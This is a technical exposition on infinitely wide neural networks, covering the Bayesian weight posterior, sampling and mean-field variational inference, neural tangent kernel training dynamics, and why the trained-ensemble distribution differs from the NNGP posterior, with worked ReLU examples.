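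Combining the limits of the individual weights does not give the network's posterior. At infinite width, there is no well-defined function from weights to outputs. With standard Gaussian weights and a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, the output for one infinite list of weights does not converge as more units are added. If the weights themselves shrink with width instead, each one is zero in the limit, and a network whose weights are all zero does not produce the GP's random functions. Hron and colleagues considered other ways to define a limit for the weights and found problems with those too. To describe the weight posterior, one has to consider all the weights jointly in a large but finite network.

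### A change of variables for the whole network

Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, found such a description. They start from the fact that a network is linear in the weights of its last layer. Let $v$ be these weights and $u$ all the others, with independent standard Gaussian priors. For a given $u$, let $\Psi$ be the matrix whose rows are the scaled responses of the last hidden layer to each training input. The outputs at the training inputs are then $\Psi v$. With Gaussian noise, inferring $v$ is ordinary Bayesian linear regression, and its posterior given $u$ is exactly Gaussian at any width:

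$$v\mid u,D\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\big(I+\sigma^{-2}\Psi^\top\Psi\big)^{-1},\qquad \mu=\sigma^{-2}\,\Sigma\,\Psi^\top y.$$

The change of variables subtracts the mean and removes the correlations, leaving the earlier layers as they are:

$$\phi=\Sigma^{-1/2}(v-\mu),\qquad u\text{ unchanged}.$$

The new variables $\phi$ are independent standard Gaussians under the posterior, whatever the value of $u$. The transformation depends on the data and on $u$, because both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ do.

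That leaves the earlier layers. Averaging over $v$ gives their posterior:

$$p(u\mid D)\;\propto\;p(u)\,\det(\hat K+\sigma^2I)^{-1/2}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,y^\top(\hat K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y\Big),\qquad \hat K=\Psi\Psi^\top.$$

The factor multiplying the prior is the marginal likelihood of a GP with kernel matrix $\hat K$, a finite network's version of the NNGP kernel computed from its own hidden units. At small widths, $\hat K$ varies between random networks, and the data are more likely under some settings of $u$ than others. As the width grows, $\hat K$ approaches the fixed matrix $K$, so the factor is nearly the same for all typical settings of $u$ and cancels when we normalise the distribution, leaving the prior.

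In the ReLU example, $\hat K$ is a single number, the output variance for fixed hidden weights, and it converges to 1 as the width grows. At width 10, a network whose $\hat K$ is one standard deviation below the mean has $\hat K\approx0.3$, and its factor is about 25% lower than at $\hat K=1$. At width 10,000, changing $\hat K$ by one standard deviation changes the factor by less than 0.1%.

The theorem is that the joint posterior of $u$ and $\phi$ converges to a standard Gaussian as the width of every hidden layer goes to infinity. The convergence is in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical. The proof requires a Gaussian prior, Gaussian noise of positive variance, a linear last layer, and convergence of $\hat K$ to $K$ both in probability and on average. These conditions hold for fully connected, convolutional and attention networks.

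For a wide network, we can therefore sample weights approximately from the posterior by drawing the earlier layers from the prior, computing their responses to the training inputs, and drawing the last layer from $\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$. The earlier layers supply random features that do not depend on the targets, so all the fitting takes place in the last layer. This is why *Beyond NNGP* (2026) describes Bayesian inference in this limit as regression with a predetermined kernel and no feature learning.

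The weight posterior is not close to the prior. Hron and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between them without the change of variables, and it converges to a positive number, equal to the divergence between the NNGP prior and the NNGP posterior. In the ReLU example that number is about 8.3, even though each weight taken separately is almost unaffected. The layers are also dependent under the posterior, because the distribution of $v$ is centred on a value computed from $u$.

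In a one-hidden-layer linear network with a single input and output coordinate, the two layers play the same role, so this construction could transform the first layer instead of the last. This generally fails once the network has a nonlinearity. With sigmoid units, for example, the data shift the sum of the output weights, and transforming only the first layer cannot undo that shift.

The theorem concerns the infinite-width limit, but there is some evidence that finite networks behave similarly. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) uses much longer sampling runs than earlier work and reports that networks with many redundant weights have structured weight posteriors aligned with the prior.

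### Sampling in the new variables

MCMC can sample a nearly standard Gaussian much more easily than the original weight posterior, whose narrow, correlated directions require small steps. For a linear model, Hron and colleagues showed that the largest usable step is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in the original variables but depends on neither $\sigma$ nor $n$ in the new ones. One can run the sampler on $u$ and $\phi$ and convert each sample back to weights. Because the sampler still uses the exact posterior density, the change of variables introduces no approximation, even in a narrow network where the infinite-width limit is inaccurate.

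They tested this with Langevin Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the log posterior and adds random noise at each step. They measured the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain's correlated samples. For a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and 256 CIFAR-10 images, the change of variables increased the effective sample size per step by a factor of about 50. The gain was still about tenfold with 40,960 images, which is far outside the theorem's conditions. A 20-layer convolutional network also gained at least tenfold with 1,024 images, but with 10,240 images, sampling worked equally well with and without the change of variables. In that case, both samplers may still not have been close to the posterior after three million steps.

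They also tried a transformation that imitates gradient descent on all the layers. It was sometimes competitive but performed worse overall, and it required far more computation. They suggest it probably performed worse because it samples from the trained-ensemble distribution, which can differ considerably from the posterior.

Langevin methods need smaller steps as the number of weights grows, even for a simple target. Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2025), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, avoided this by using a proposal designed for high dimensions, the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson method. If $z$ is the current value of all the transformed variables, the method proposes

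$$z'=\sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z+\beta\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

and then accepts or rejects it by the usual MCMC rule. If $z$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, so does $z'$. Since the posterior approaches that distribution, Pezzetti and colleagues could prove that the probability of acceptance goes to 1 as the width grows, for any fixed $\beta$ below 1. They proved the same for a version that samples only the earlier layers by MCMC and then draws the last layer exactly.

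Successive samples can be highly correlated even when the method accepts every proposal. Their correlation is then $\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, which is 0.98 for $\beta=0.2$ and 0.99995 for $\beta=0.01$. In experiments with one-hidden-layer networks of 512 to 8,192 units, the smallest $\beta$ gave highly correlated samples. With the larger values, the effective sample size rose with width, while the Langevin method's stayed very low. In narrower networks, a variant that uses gradients did better.

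### Factorised approximations lose the data

Sampling is expensive, so many users of Bayesian networks turn to variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the weight posterior. The commonest family makes every weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance. This is the factorised, or mean-field, approximation. The search chooses the distribution $Q$ that maximises

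$$\mathbb E_{Q}[\log p(y\mid X,w)]-\mathrm{KL}(Q,P),$$

where $P$ is the prior. The first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior.

The weight posterior in a wide network depends heavily on relationships between weights, so a factorised approximation, which treats the weights as independent, may be poor. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for any fixed dataset, the predictions of the best factorised approximation can converge to those of the prior as the width grows. The true posterior of the same network converges to the NNGP posterior, which fits the data.

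The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with standard Gaussian priors and Gaussian noise of constant variance. The activation function must be Lipschitz (its slope is bounded) and odd ($g(-z)=-g(z)$), as tanh and the identity are. A more general version, which treats the output bias separately, also covers sigmoid units, since a sigmoid is an odd function plus a constant.

In the true posterior of a network with one hidden layer, an output weight tends to be higher if its hidden unit responds positively to an input with a positive target, and lower if the unit responds negatively. If the activation is odd, these two cases cancel when we average over the hidden weights, so the output weight has mean zero. The mean prediction then depends entirely on how the output weight varies with the hidden weights, and a factorised approximation discards this information by making them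 independent.

It could still fit the data by shifting the means of the weights in both layers, but this becomes too costly. Take $f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_jv_j\,g(u_jx)$ with a single input coordinate and a slope of at most 1. Independence gives $\mathbb E_Q[v_jg(u_jx)]=\mathbb E_Q[v_j]\,\mathbb E_Q[g(u_jx)]$, and the second factor is zero if $u_j$ has mean zero, because $g$ is odd. More generally, it is at most $|\mathbb E_Q[u_j]|$ in size at $x=1$. The KL penalty is at least half the sum of all the squared means, so

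$$\big|\mathbb E_Q[f(1)]\big|\;\le\;\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_j\big|\mathbb E_Q[v_j]\big|\,\big|\mathbb E_Q[u_j]\big|\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}{\sqrt m}.$$

To keep the same mean prediction, the penalty would have to grow as $\sqrt m$. But the best $Q$ must score at least as well as the prior, which has no penalty and whose misfit to the data stays bounded as the width grows. The penalty for the best $Q$ therefore stays below a constant independent of width, so the mean prediction goes to zero. Coker and colleagues use a similar but longer argument for the variance. With Gaussian noise, the fit to the data depends only on these means and variances. $Q$'s advantage in fit over the prior therefore vanishes, so the KL divergence goes to zero and the distribution of predictions reverts to the prior.

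For example, suppose $g$ is the identity and the only observation is $y=1$ at $x=1$, with noise variance 0.1. The NNGP posterior mean at $x=1$ is 0.91. The penalty is at most 10, so the bound limits the factorised mean to 0.1 at width 10,000. The actual factorised mean is exactly zero at every width above 100, according to the formula for linear networks with one hidden layer in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026).

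Coker and colleagues also acknowledge that their bounds are too loose to be useful for networks of the widths people normally train. In their experiments, the effect appears at much smaller widths than the bounds require. With two observations, at $-1$ and $+1$, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width exceeded 1,000. Test error increased with width for tanh networks on two real and several synthetic datasets.

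The theorem doesn't extend to ReLU, which is not an odd function. Hidden ReLU units have a positive average response, so raising the mean of every output weight by $c/\sqrt m$ changes the prediction by $c$ times that average, and the penalty is only $c^2/2$ whatever the width. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which the best factorised approximation does not revert to the prior mean. A ReLU network about four million units wide fitted that dataset, but its predictions on the two-observation dataset still closely resembled the prior. Wider ReLU networks also fitted the other datasets less well, though it was unclear whether they were approaching the prior.

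A common remedy is to multiply the KL penalty by a factor $T$ below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out how quickly $T$ must shrink with width in the linear case. The mean prediction begins to depend on the data when $T$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, and with a suitable constant it matches the NNGP posterior mean. The variance stays at its prior value until $T$ is proportional to $1/m$, but by then the mean is the least-squares prediction, with no shrinkage towards the prior. Setting $T$ to a constant multiple of a power of the width can therefore recover the mean or the variance of the NNGP posterior, but not both.

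## What gradient descent does to an infinitely wide network

Most users of neural networks draw random weights and train them, rather than sampling from a weight posterior. The NNGP kernel $K$ describes only the network before training. Predicting the trained network also requires knowing how changes to the weights affect the function. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that, in a very wide network, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ describes this effect and stays almost unchanged during training.

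### From weight changes to output changes

Suppose training minimises the squared error $L(w)=\frac12\sum_i(f(x_i,w)-y_i)^2$. As the steps of gradient descent become smaller and more numerous, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_w f_t(x_i).$$

Here $f_t$ is the function the network computes at training time $t$, and $f_t(x_i)-y_i$ is the residual at $x_i$. The output at any input $x$ changes only because the weights do, so the chain rule gives

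$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta_t(x,x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad \Theta_t(x,x')=\nabla_w f_t(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_t(x').$$

The inner product $\Theta_t$ is the tangent kernel. It measures how much a step that corrects the output at one input also changes the output at another. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the correction at $x_i$ has no immediate effect at $x$.

These equations are exact for any differentiable model of any size. But $\Theta_t$ depends on the current weights, so it generally changes during training, and the equation for $f_t$ then has no simple solution.

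The ReLU network from the earlier sections, $f(x)=\sqrt{2/m}\sum_jv_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x)$, shows what the kernel looks like. The derivative with respect to $v_j$ is $\sqrt{2/m}\,\max(0,u_j\cdot x)$. The gradient with respect to $u_j$ is $\sqrt{2/m}\,v_j\,x$ if the unit is active and zero if it is not. The inner product is therefore

$$\Theta_0(x,x')=\frac2m\sum_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x)\max(0,u_j\cdot x')+\frac{2\,x\cdot x'}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{active on both}}v_j^2.$$

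As the width grows, the first sum converges to $K$. In the second, $v_j^2$ has mean 1, and a random unit is active on both inputs with probability $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. For inputs of length 1, the limit is

$$\Theta=K+\frac{(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi}.$$

The $K$ term comes from training the output weights, and the other term comes from training the hidden weights. For identical inputs, each term is 1, so $\Theta=2$. For inputs at a right angle, the hidden-weight term is 0, so $\Theta=K=0.318$.

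For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues derived a recursion that runs alongside the one for $K$. In the notation used for that recursion, with $g'$ for the slope of the nonlinearity,

$$\Theta^0=K^0,\qquad \Theta^{l}(x,x')=K^{l}(x,x')+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[g'(s)\,g'(t)\big]\,\Theta^{l-1}(x,x').$$

Again, $K^l$ is the contribution of the last layer, and the rest comes from all the layers before it. With two hidden ReLU layers, $\Theta$ is 3 for identical inputs and 0.686 for inputs at a right angle.

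### Why the kernel stays constant

At initialisation, the sums in the kernel are averages over many independent units, so by the law of large numbers $\Theta_0$ is nearly the same for every random start. It is less obvious that $\Theta_t$ stays at this value during training.

Suppose the ReLU network has 10,000 hidden units, its only training example is $y_1=1$ at $x_1$, and its output there starts at 0. If the kernel stays at 2, the residual shrinks as $e^{-2t}$. By the end of training, an output weight whose unit has $u_j\cdot x_1=1$ has moved by about 0.007, compared with an initial standard deviation of 1. The hidden weights move by similarly small amounts. As with the weight posterior, these small shifts add up, raising the output at $x_1$ to 1.

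Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that the small change in each weight does not explain why the kernel stays constant. Each weight moves by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, but the number of weights is proportional to $m$, so the total distance the weight vector travels does not shrink with width. In the example, this distance is about 0.71 at any large width. It could not be much shorter, because the output has to change by 1 and the gradient has length $\sqrt2$. For a general function, moving that far could change the gradient substantially.

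Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network having very little curvature along the path its weights take during training. A model's tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how far it is from linear. They show that for wide networks with a linear output layer, the norm of the Hessian shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors, while the length of the gradient stays about the same.

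In the ReLU example, the difference arises because each unit adds its own term to the output. The second derivative with respect to weights of two different units is therefore zero, so the Hessian splits into one block per unit. Its norm is that of the largest block, $\sqrt{2/m}$, or 0.014 at width 10,000. The squared length of the gradient, by contrast, is a sum over all the units. Moving the weights a distance of 0.71 therefore changes the output by 1 to first order, while the second-order change is at most $\tfrac12\times0.014\times0.5\approx0.004$.

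This calculation ignores the kink in the ReLU. On average about 11 of the 10,000 units switch off at $x_1$ during training, which lowers $\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ by about 0.004 from its initial value of 2.

Width alone doesn't guarantee a constant kernel. Liu and colleagues show that applying a nonlinear function to the final output keeps the Hessian from vanishing, even though each weight still moves very little. A narrow layer between wide ones generally has the same effect.

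*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls training "lazy" whenever a model behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. It shows that scaling up the output can make almost any model train this way, if the output starts close to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that this is a different mechanism. The random networks considered here start with outputs of ordinary size, which are not scaled up.

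Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant over any fixed period of training with squared error. Their proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity and takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a 2022 survey by Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, reports that Yang and Littwin later extended the result to a very wide class of architectures, including transformers.

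### The function at the end of training

With a constant kernel, the equation for the outputs becomes linear and has an exact solution. Let $r_t=f_t(X)-y$ be the list of residuals. Then $dr_t/dt=-\Theta(X,X)\,r_t$, so

$$r_t=e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\,r_0.$$

Along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, the residual shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of 0.0457, with an eigenvector almost constant across the images, and a second eigenvalue of 0.00108. Training therefore reduces the average error about forty times faster than the next-fastest pattern of errors. They suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since patterns with small eigenvalues are often mostly noise.

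Putting $r_t$ into the equation for a new input and integrating over time gives

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

As $t$ grows, the exponential vanishes:

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(f_0(X)-y\big).$$

The trained function is the random initial function plus a correction that is linear in the initial residuals. At a training input, the correction cancels the residual, so the trained function equals the target. At any other input $x$, the correction subtracts a weighted sum of the training residuals, with weights $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$.

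The same formula describes the training of a simpler model, the linearised network

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,w_0)+\nabla_wf(x,w_0)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

where $w_0$ is the vector of starting weights. This model is linear in its weights but not in its inputs. As Lee and colleagues showed in 2019, gradient descent does the same thing to an infinitely wide network as to its linearisation. The gradients at the starting weights serve as a fixed set of features, and training only chooses how to combine them.

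In the ReLU example with one training point and a test input at a right angle to it, the coefficient is $0.318/2=0.159$. Suppose a random network starts with output $-1$ at $x_1$ and $0.5$ at $x_*$. Training raises the output at $x_1$ by 2, to the target of 1, and the output at $x_*$ by $0.159\times2=0.318$, to 0.818.

If we condition the same network on the same observation, the coefficient is 0.318, exactly twice as large as with gradient descent. The difference comes from the hidden weights. Gradient descent moves each $u_j$ parallel to $x_1$, which does not change $u_j\cdot x_*$ when the two inputs are perpendicular. Training the hidden weights therefore produces half of the change in the output at $x_1$ but does not affect the output at $x_*$, which changes only through the output weights.

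The final formula requires $\Theta(X,X)$ to be invertible. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is invertible for networks with biases and a non-polynomial nonlinearity whenever the training inputs are distinct points on the unit sphere. The ReLU example has no biases, and its kernel matrix is singular if, for example, the training inputs are three pairs of opposite points in a plane. The restriction on $f(x)-f(-x)$ described earlier prevents such a network from fitting arbitrary targets at those points.

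### The mean and covariance over random starts

So far the starting function $f_0$ has been a single draw. Over many draws it follows a GP with mean zero and kernel $K$. Write $A(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ for the row of coefficients. Then

$$f_\infty(x)=A(x)\,y+\big[f_0(x)-A(x)f_0(X)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every start. The bracket is a linear combination of jointly Gaussian values, so the trained functions also follow a GP. This is the trained-ensemble distribution, and its mean and covariance are

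$$\mu(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,y,$$

$$\Sigma(x,x')=K(x,x')-A(x)K(X,x')-K(x,X)A(x')^\top+A(x)K(X,X)A(x')^\top.$$

For training that stops at time $t$, one replaces $A(x)$ with $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)t})$ in both formulas.

$K$ appears because it is the covariance of the networks' random initial functions, and $\Theta$ appears because it determines how training changes each of them. The mean contains $\Theta$ but not $K$ because the initial functions average to zero. Jacot and colleagues noted that conditioning a GP with prior kernel $\Theta$ on the data gives the same mean. It gives a different covariance, because the initial functions were not drawn from that GP.

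If $\Theta$ is a constant multiple of $K$, the constant cancels in $A(x)$ and both formulas reduce to the NNGP posterior. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network with no biases and an identity activation function, which they note as a possible exception to their claim that the trained-ensemble distribution is not a posterior.

With one training example and a target of 1, the two distributions compare as follows at several angles from the training input.

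| Angle | $K$ | $\Theta$ | NNGP mean | NNGP variance | Trained mean | Trained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.942 | 0.609 | 0.629 | 0.471 | 0.648 |
| 90° | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.899 | 0.159 | 0.924 |
| 120° | 0.109 | −0.058 | 0.109 | 0.988 | −0.029 | 1.007 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trained variance at 90° is $1-2\times0.159\times0.318+0.159^2=0.924$. Neither the mean nor the variance matches the NNGP posterior. The discrepancy remains with a second hidden layer, where the trained mean at 90° is 0.229 and the variance is 0.827, compared with 0.494 and 0.756 for the NNGP posterior.

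At 120° the two means have opposite signs. Training the output weights raises the prediction there, but training the hidden weights lowers it by more, because the test input has a negative dot product with $x_1$. The trained variance is also slightly larger than the prior variance of 1, so the networks' predictions at this input vary more after training than before. Conditioning a GP never increases the variance. Among all linear corrections of $f_0(x)$ using $f_0(X)$, the NNGP coefficients give the smallest variance, so the variance of the trained ensemble is never below that of the NNGP posterior.

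The table depends on how the network is parameterised, although $K$ does not. The example uses the NTK parameterisation, which has standard Gaussian weights and a factor of $\sqrt{2/m}$ in front of the sum. Practitioners more often use the standard parameterisation, which drops the factor and gives the output weights an initial variance of $2/m$. The random functions are the same, but they change differently under gradient descent. Golikov and colleagues show that in the standard parameterisation the tangent kernel grows in proportion to the width, and that for one hidden layer nearly all of it comes from the output weights.

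Dividing the learning rate by the width, as Lee and colleagues do, makes the training dynamics stable again. But if all the weights share that rate, the example's hidden weights contribute almost nothing to $\Theta$, which becomes proportional to $K$, and the trained mean at a right angle is 0.318 instead of 0.159. Using a different learning rate for each layer can recover the original $\Theta$. With more than one hidden layer, the weights between hidden layers still contribute to $\Theta$, so $\Theta$ and $K$ generally differ in the standard parameterisation too.

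### Step size and width

Real training takes steps of a finite size $\eta$, the learning rate. With a constant kernel, each step multiplies the residual along an eigenvector by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the residual grows instead of shrinking if $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda$. Lee and colleagues proved their results for

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\Theta(X,X)$. When the smallest eigenvalue is tiny, as it usually is for large datasets, this is almost the same as the stability limit $2/\lambda_{\max}$. In the example with one training point, both eigenvalues are 2, so the condition is $\eta<0.5$, although the steps are stable up to 1.

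Under this condition, and with $\lambda_{\min}$ above zero, the network's output differs from that of its linearisation by at most order $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training, with probability close to 1. The same bound applies to the change in the kernel. The predictions therefore converge in distribution to the Gaussian above as the widths of all the hidden layers grow together. The proof assumes that the slope of the activation function is bounded and changes at a bounded rate, which holds for tanh but not ReLU.

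Networks can also train successfully with steps that are too large for this theory. Bahri and colleagues describe a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinearity and a single training example, whose tangent kernel starts at $\lambda_0$. For learning rates between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, the loss first rises until the output is of order $\sqrt m$. The kernel then shrinks until the steps are stable, and training converges. This change in the kernel does not vanish as the width grows, so the formulas for the trained ensemble no longer apply. Bahri and colleagues report similar behavior in a wide range of realistic networks.

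The $1/\sqrt m$ bound limits the difference between a network and its own linearisation. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, compared the distribution of trained networks directly with the Gaussian. They measured the difference by the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average squared gap achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions. For a single prediction after a fixed training time, they proved that the squared distance is at most of order $\log m/m$.

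Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth, bounded activations. The bound also includes a term that grows as the eighth power of the training time. This term is harmless if the training time grows no faster than some power of the width, but because of it the bound doesn't cover training that continues indefinitely at a fixed width. As a check, they trained 10,000 networks on a single example at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the distance fell roughly as a power of the width.

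### Tests with finite networks

Lee and colleagues ran the main test of the trained-ensemble formula. They trained 100 networks from different random starts, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units and no biases. All the networks trained on the same 128 examples, using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. Lee and colleagues then recorded the networks' outputs at points on the straight line between two training inputs from different classes.

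They plotted the mean of the 100 outputs, and a band of two standard deviations around it, at several times during training. Both followed the formulas closely throughout. At the end of training, the band was similar to the NNGP posterior's but visibly different. The networks therefore approached the distribution whose formulas contain both kernels, as the theory predicts. The comparison covers a single line through the input space and relies on plots instead of a numerical measure of fit.

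Other experiments gave similar results. Jacot and colleagues had earlier trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of a circle. The mean and spread appeared close to the infinite-width values even at width 50, though ten networks give only a rough estimate of a variance. In *Neural Tangents*, which introduced a software library for such calculations, Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained 100 networks of width 2,048 on noisy samples of a sine curve. The ensemble's mean and band of two standard deviations agreed closely with the formula.

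Lee and colleagues also tested the steps of the derivation separately. They measured how far the weights and the kernel move by training ReLU networks with three hidden layers, at a range of widths, on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. The relative change in the weights fell as $1/\sqrt m$ for the first and last layers and as $1/m$ between hidden layers. The tangent kernel's relative change fell at close to $1/m$, faster than the proved bound.

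In another test, they used the linearised network to predict how individual outputs and weights would change during training. The network had five hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU units and learned to tell horses from planes in 256 small photographs. The predictions were accurate, and more accurate with the network's own starting kernel than with the infinite-width $\Theta$. At finite width, the kernel varies more between random starts than it changes during training. In the one-hidden-layer ReLU example at width 10,000, the starting value of $\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ has a standard deviation of about 0.035 across networks, and training changes it by about 0.004.

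The agreement also held for a wide residual network with 1,024 channels, a kind of convolutional network used in practice. Lee and colleagues trained the network and its linearisation on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using small random batches and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The two had similar outputs and accuracy throughout, although the proofs do not cover this training method.

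The gap between a network and its linearisation grew when Lee and colleagues increased the training set from 32 to 4,096 examples, and shrank as they made the network wider. The formulas are therefore most reliable for networks that are very wide for the size of their dataset and are trained in small steps. Bahri and colleagues note that such networks do not learn features. But at large finite width, the kernel adapts to the data during training, and the leading correction is proportional to $1/m$.

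## Why the trained ensemble's distribution is not a posterior

Lee and colleagues observed that the distribution of infinitely wide networks trained in all layers with squared error is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when $\Theta$ is a constant multiple of $K$. Later work repeats the observation, such as the survey *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022). The observation can be proved with only one training point.

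### A proof from one training point

Suppose a Bayesian model makes the same predictions as the trained ensemble for every dataset. The trained networks all pass exactly through their targets, so the model must treat each target as an exact value of the function. Let its prior be a GP with mean zero and kernel $k$. After one observation $y$ at $x'$, the model's mean at $x$ is $k(x,x')\,y/k(x',x')$, and the trained ensemble's mean is $\Theta(x,x')\,y/\Theta(x',x')$. For these to agree at every pair of inputs, we need

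$$k(x,x')=c(x')\,\Theta(x,x'),\qquad c(x')=\frac{k(x',x')}{\Theta(x',x')}.$$

Both kernels are symmetric, so swapping $x$ and $x'$ gives $c(x)=c(x')$ whenever $\Theta(x,x')$ is not zero. In the ReLU example, $\Theta$ is zero for opposite inputs, but both have a nonzero $\Theta$ with an input at a right angle to them, so $c$ is the same for them too. The prior kernel must therefore be $k=c\,\Theta$ for a single constant $c$.

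The model must also match the ensemble when there are no data. The model's prediction is then its prior, and the ensemble consists of untrained networks, whose kernel is $K$. So $k=K$, and $K$ must be a multiple of $\Theta$. In the ReLU example, $K$ is not a multiple of $\Theta$, because $K/\Theta$ is $\tfrac12$ for identical inputs and 1 for orthogonal inputs.

The trained ensemble's distribution would not be a posterior even if we left out the case without data and treated the random start as only a device for running the algorithm, because the variances conflict as well. With $k=c\,\Theta$, the model's variance after one observation is $c$ times $\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,x')^2/\Theta(x',x')$. No single $c$ matches the trained variances in the ReLU example, since $c$ would have to be 0.417 at 60 degrees, 0.474 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at 180 degrees.

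A non-Gaussian prior does not help either. The model would have to predict $f(x)$ from $f(x')$, and $f(x')$ from $f(x)$, each time with a Gaussian whose mean is proportional to the observed value and whose variance is constant. Only a joint Gaussian distribution has this property, which is the case ruled out above.

### When the kernels are proportional

Lee and colleagues' example of the exception is a network with an identity activation and no biases. Each layer of weights contributes $K$ to the tangent kernel, so with $L$ hidden layers $\Theta=(L+1)K$, and training gives exactly the NNGP posterior.

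Adding biases is enough to break the proportionality. With one hidden layer and all weight and bias variances set to 1, the recursions give $K=2+s$ and $\Theta=3+2s$, where $s=x\cdot x'/d$. The network still computes only affine functions of its input, but the trained ensemble is no longer a posterior.

The one-hidden-layer ReLU network also falls under the exception if it uses the standard parameterisation and the same learning rate for all its weights, because $\Theta$ is then proportional to $K$. So even with the same architecture and the same distribution of functions at initialisation, whether training gives a posterior can depend on the relative learning rates of the layers.

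### The missing variance

The proof shows that the kernels conflict but not where the conflict comes from. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trace it to the layers before the last. Let $v$ be the last layer's weights and $u$ all the others, with starting values $v_0$ and $u_0$. He and colleagues split the linearised network into two parts:

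$$f^{\text{lin}}(x)=\big[f_0(x)+\nabla_vf_0(x)\cdot(v-v_0)\big]+\big[0+\nabla_uf_0(x)\cdot(u-u_0)\big].$$

The first bracket behaves like a Bayesian linear model. The untrained output is the last layer's random weights multiplied by the responses of the last hidden layer, and those same responses determine how training the last layer changes the output. The kernel $K$ therefore describes both the randomness of the untrained output and the effect of training the last layer.

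In the second bracket, $\Theta-K$ describes the effect of training, but the starting value is exactly zero. For the two to match, the untrained function would need an extra random component with covariance $\Theta-K$. He et al. call this the missing variance and correct for it by adding such a component to each network before training.

The training run from the ReLU example shows what goes wrong without it. The output at $x_1$ had to rise by 2, and the hidden weights and the output weights each supplied half. The untrained function has only one random component, with kernel $K$, so the whole difference of 2 is evidence about that component, and the output at an input perpendicular to $x_1$ should rise by $0.318\times2\approx0.637$. Gradient descent raises it by only 0.318, because the hidden weights' half of the change has no effect there. An equal split would be correct if the untrained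 function were the sum of two independent random components, each with variance 1 at $x_1$, because the observation would then be equally informative about both.

More of the variance is missing in deeper networks. For ReLU networks with this scaling and inputs of length 1, $K(x_1,x_1)$ is 1 at any depth, while $\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ is one more than the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers, the last layer therefore supplies a quarter of the correction at a training point.

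### Averaging over the labels

The law of total probability gives a more direct test that doesn't require searching for a prior. Before someone learns a label, their prediction must equal the average of the predictions they would make after seeing each possible value of that label, weighted by how probable each value now seems to them. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) discuss a version of this requirement called temporal coherence, which they credit to the statistician Michael Goldstein.

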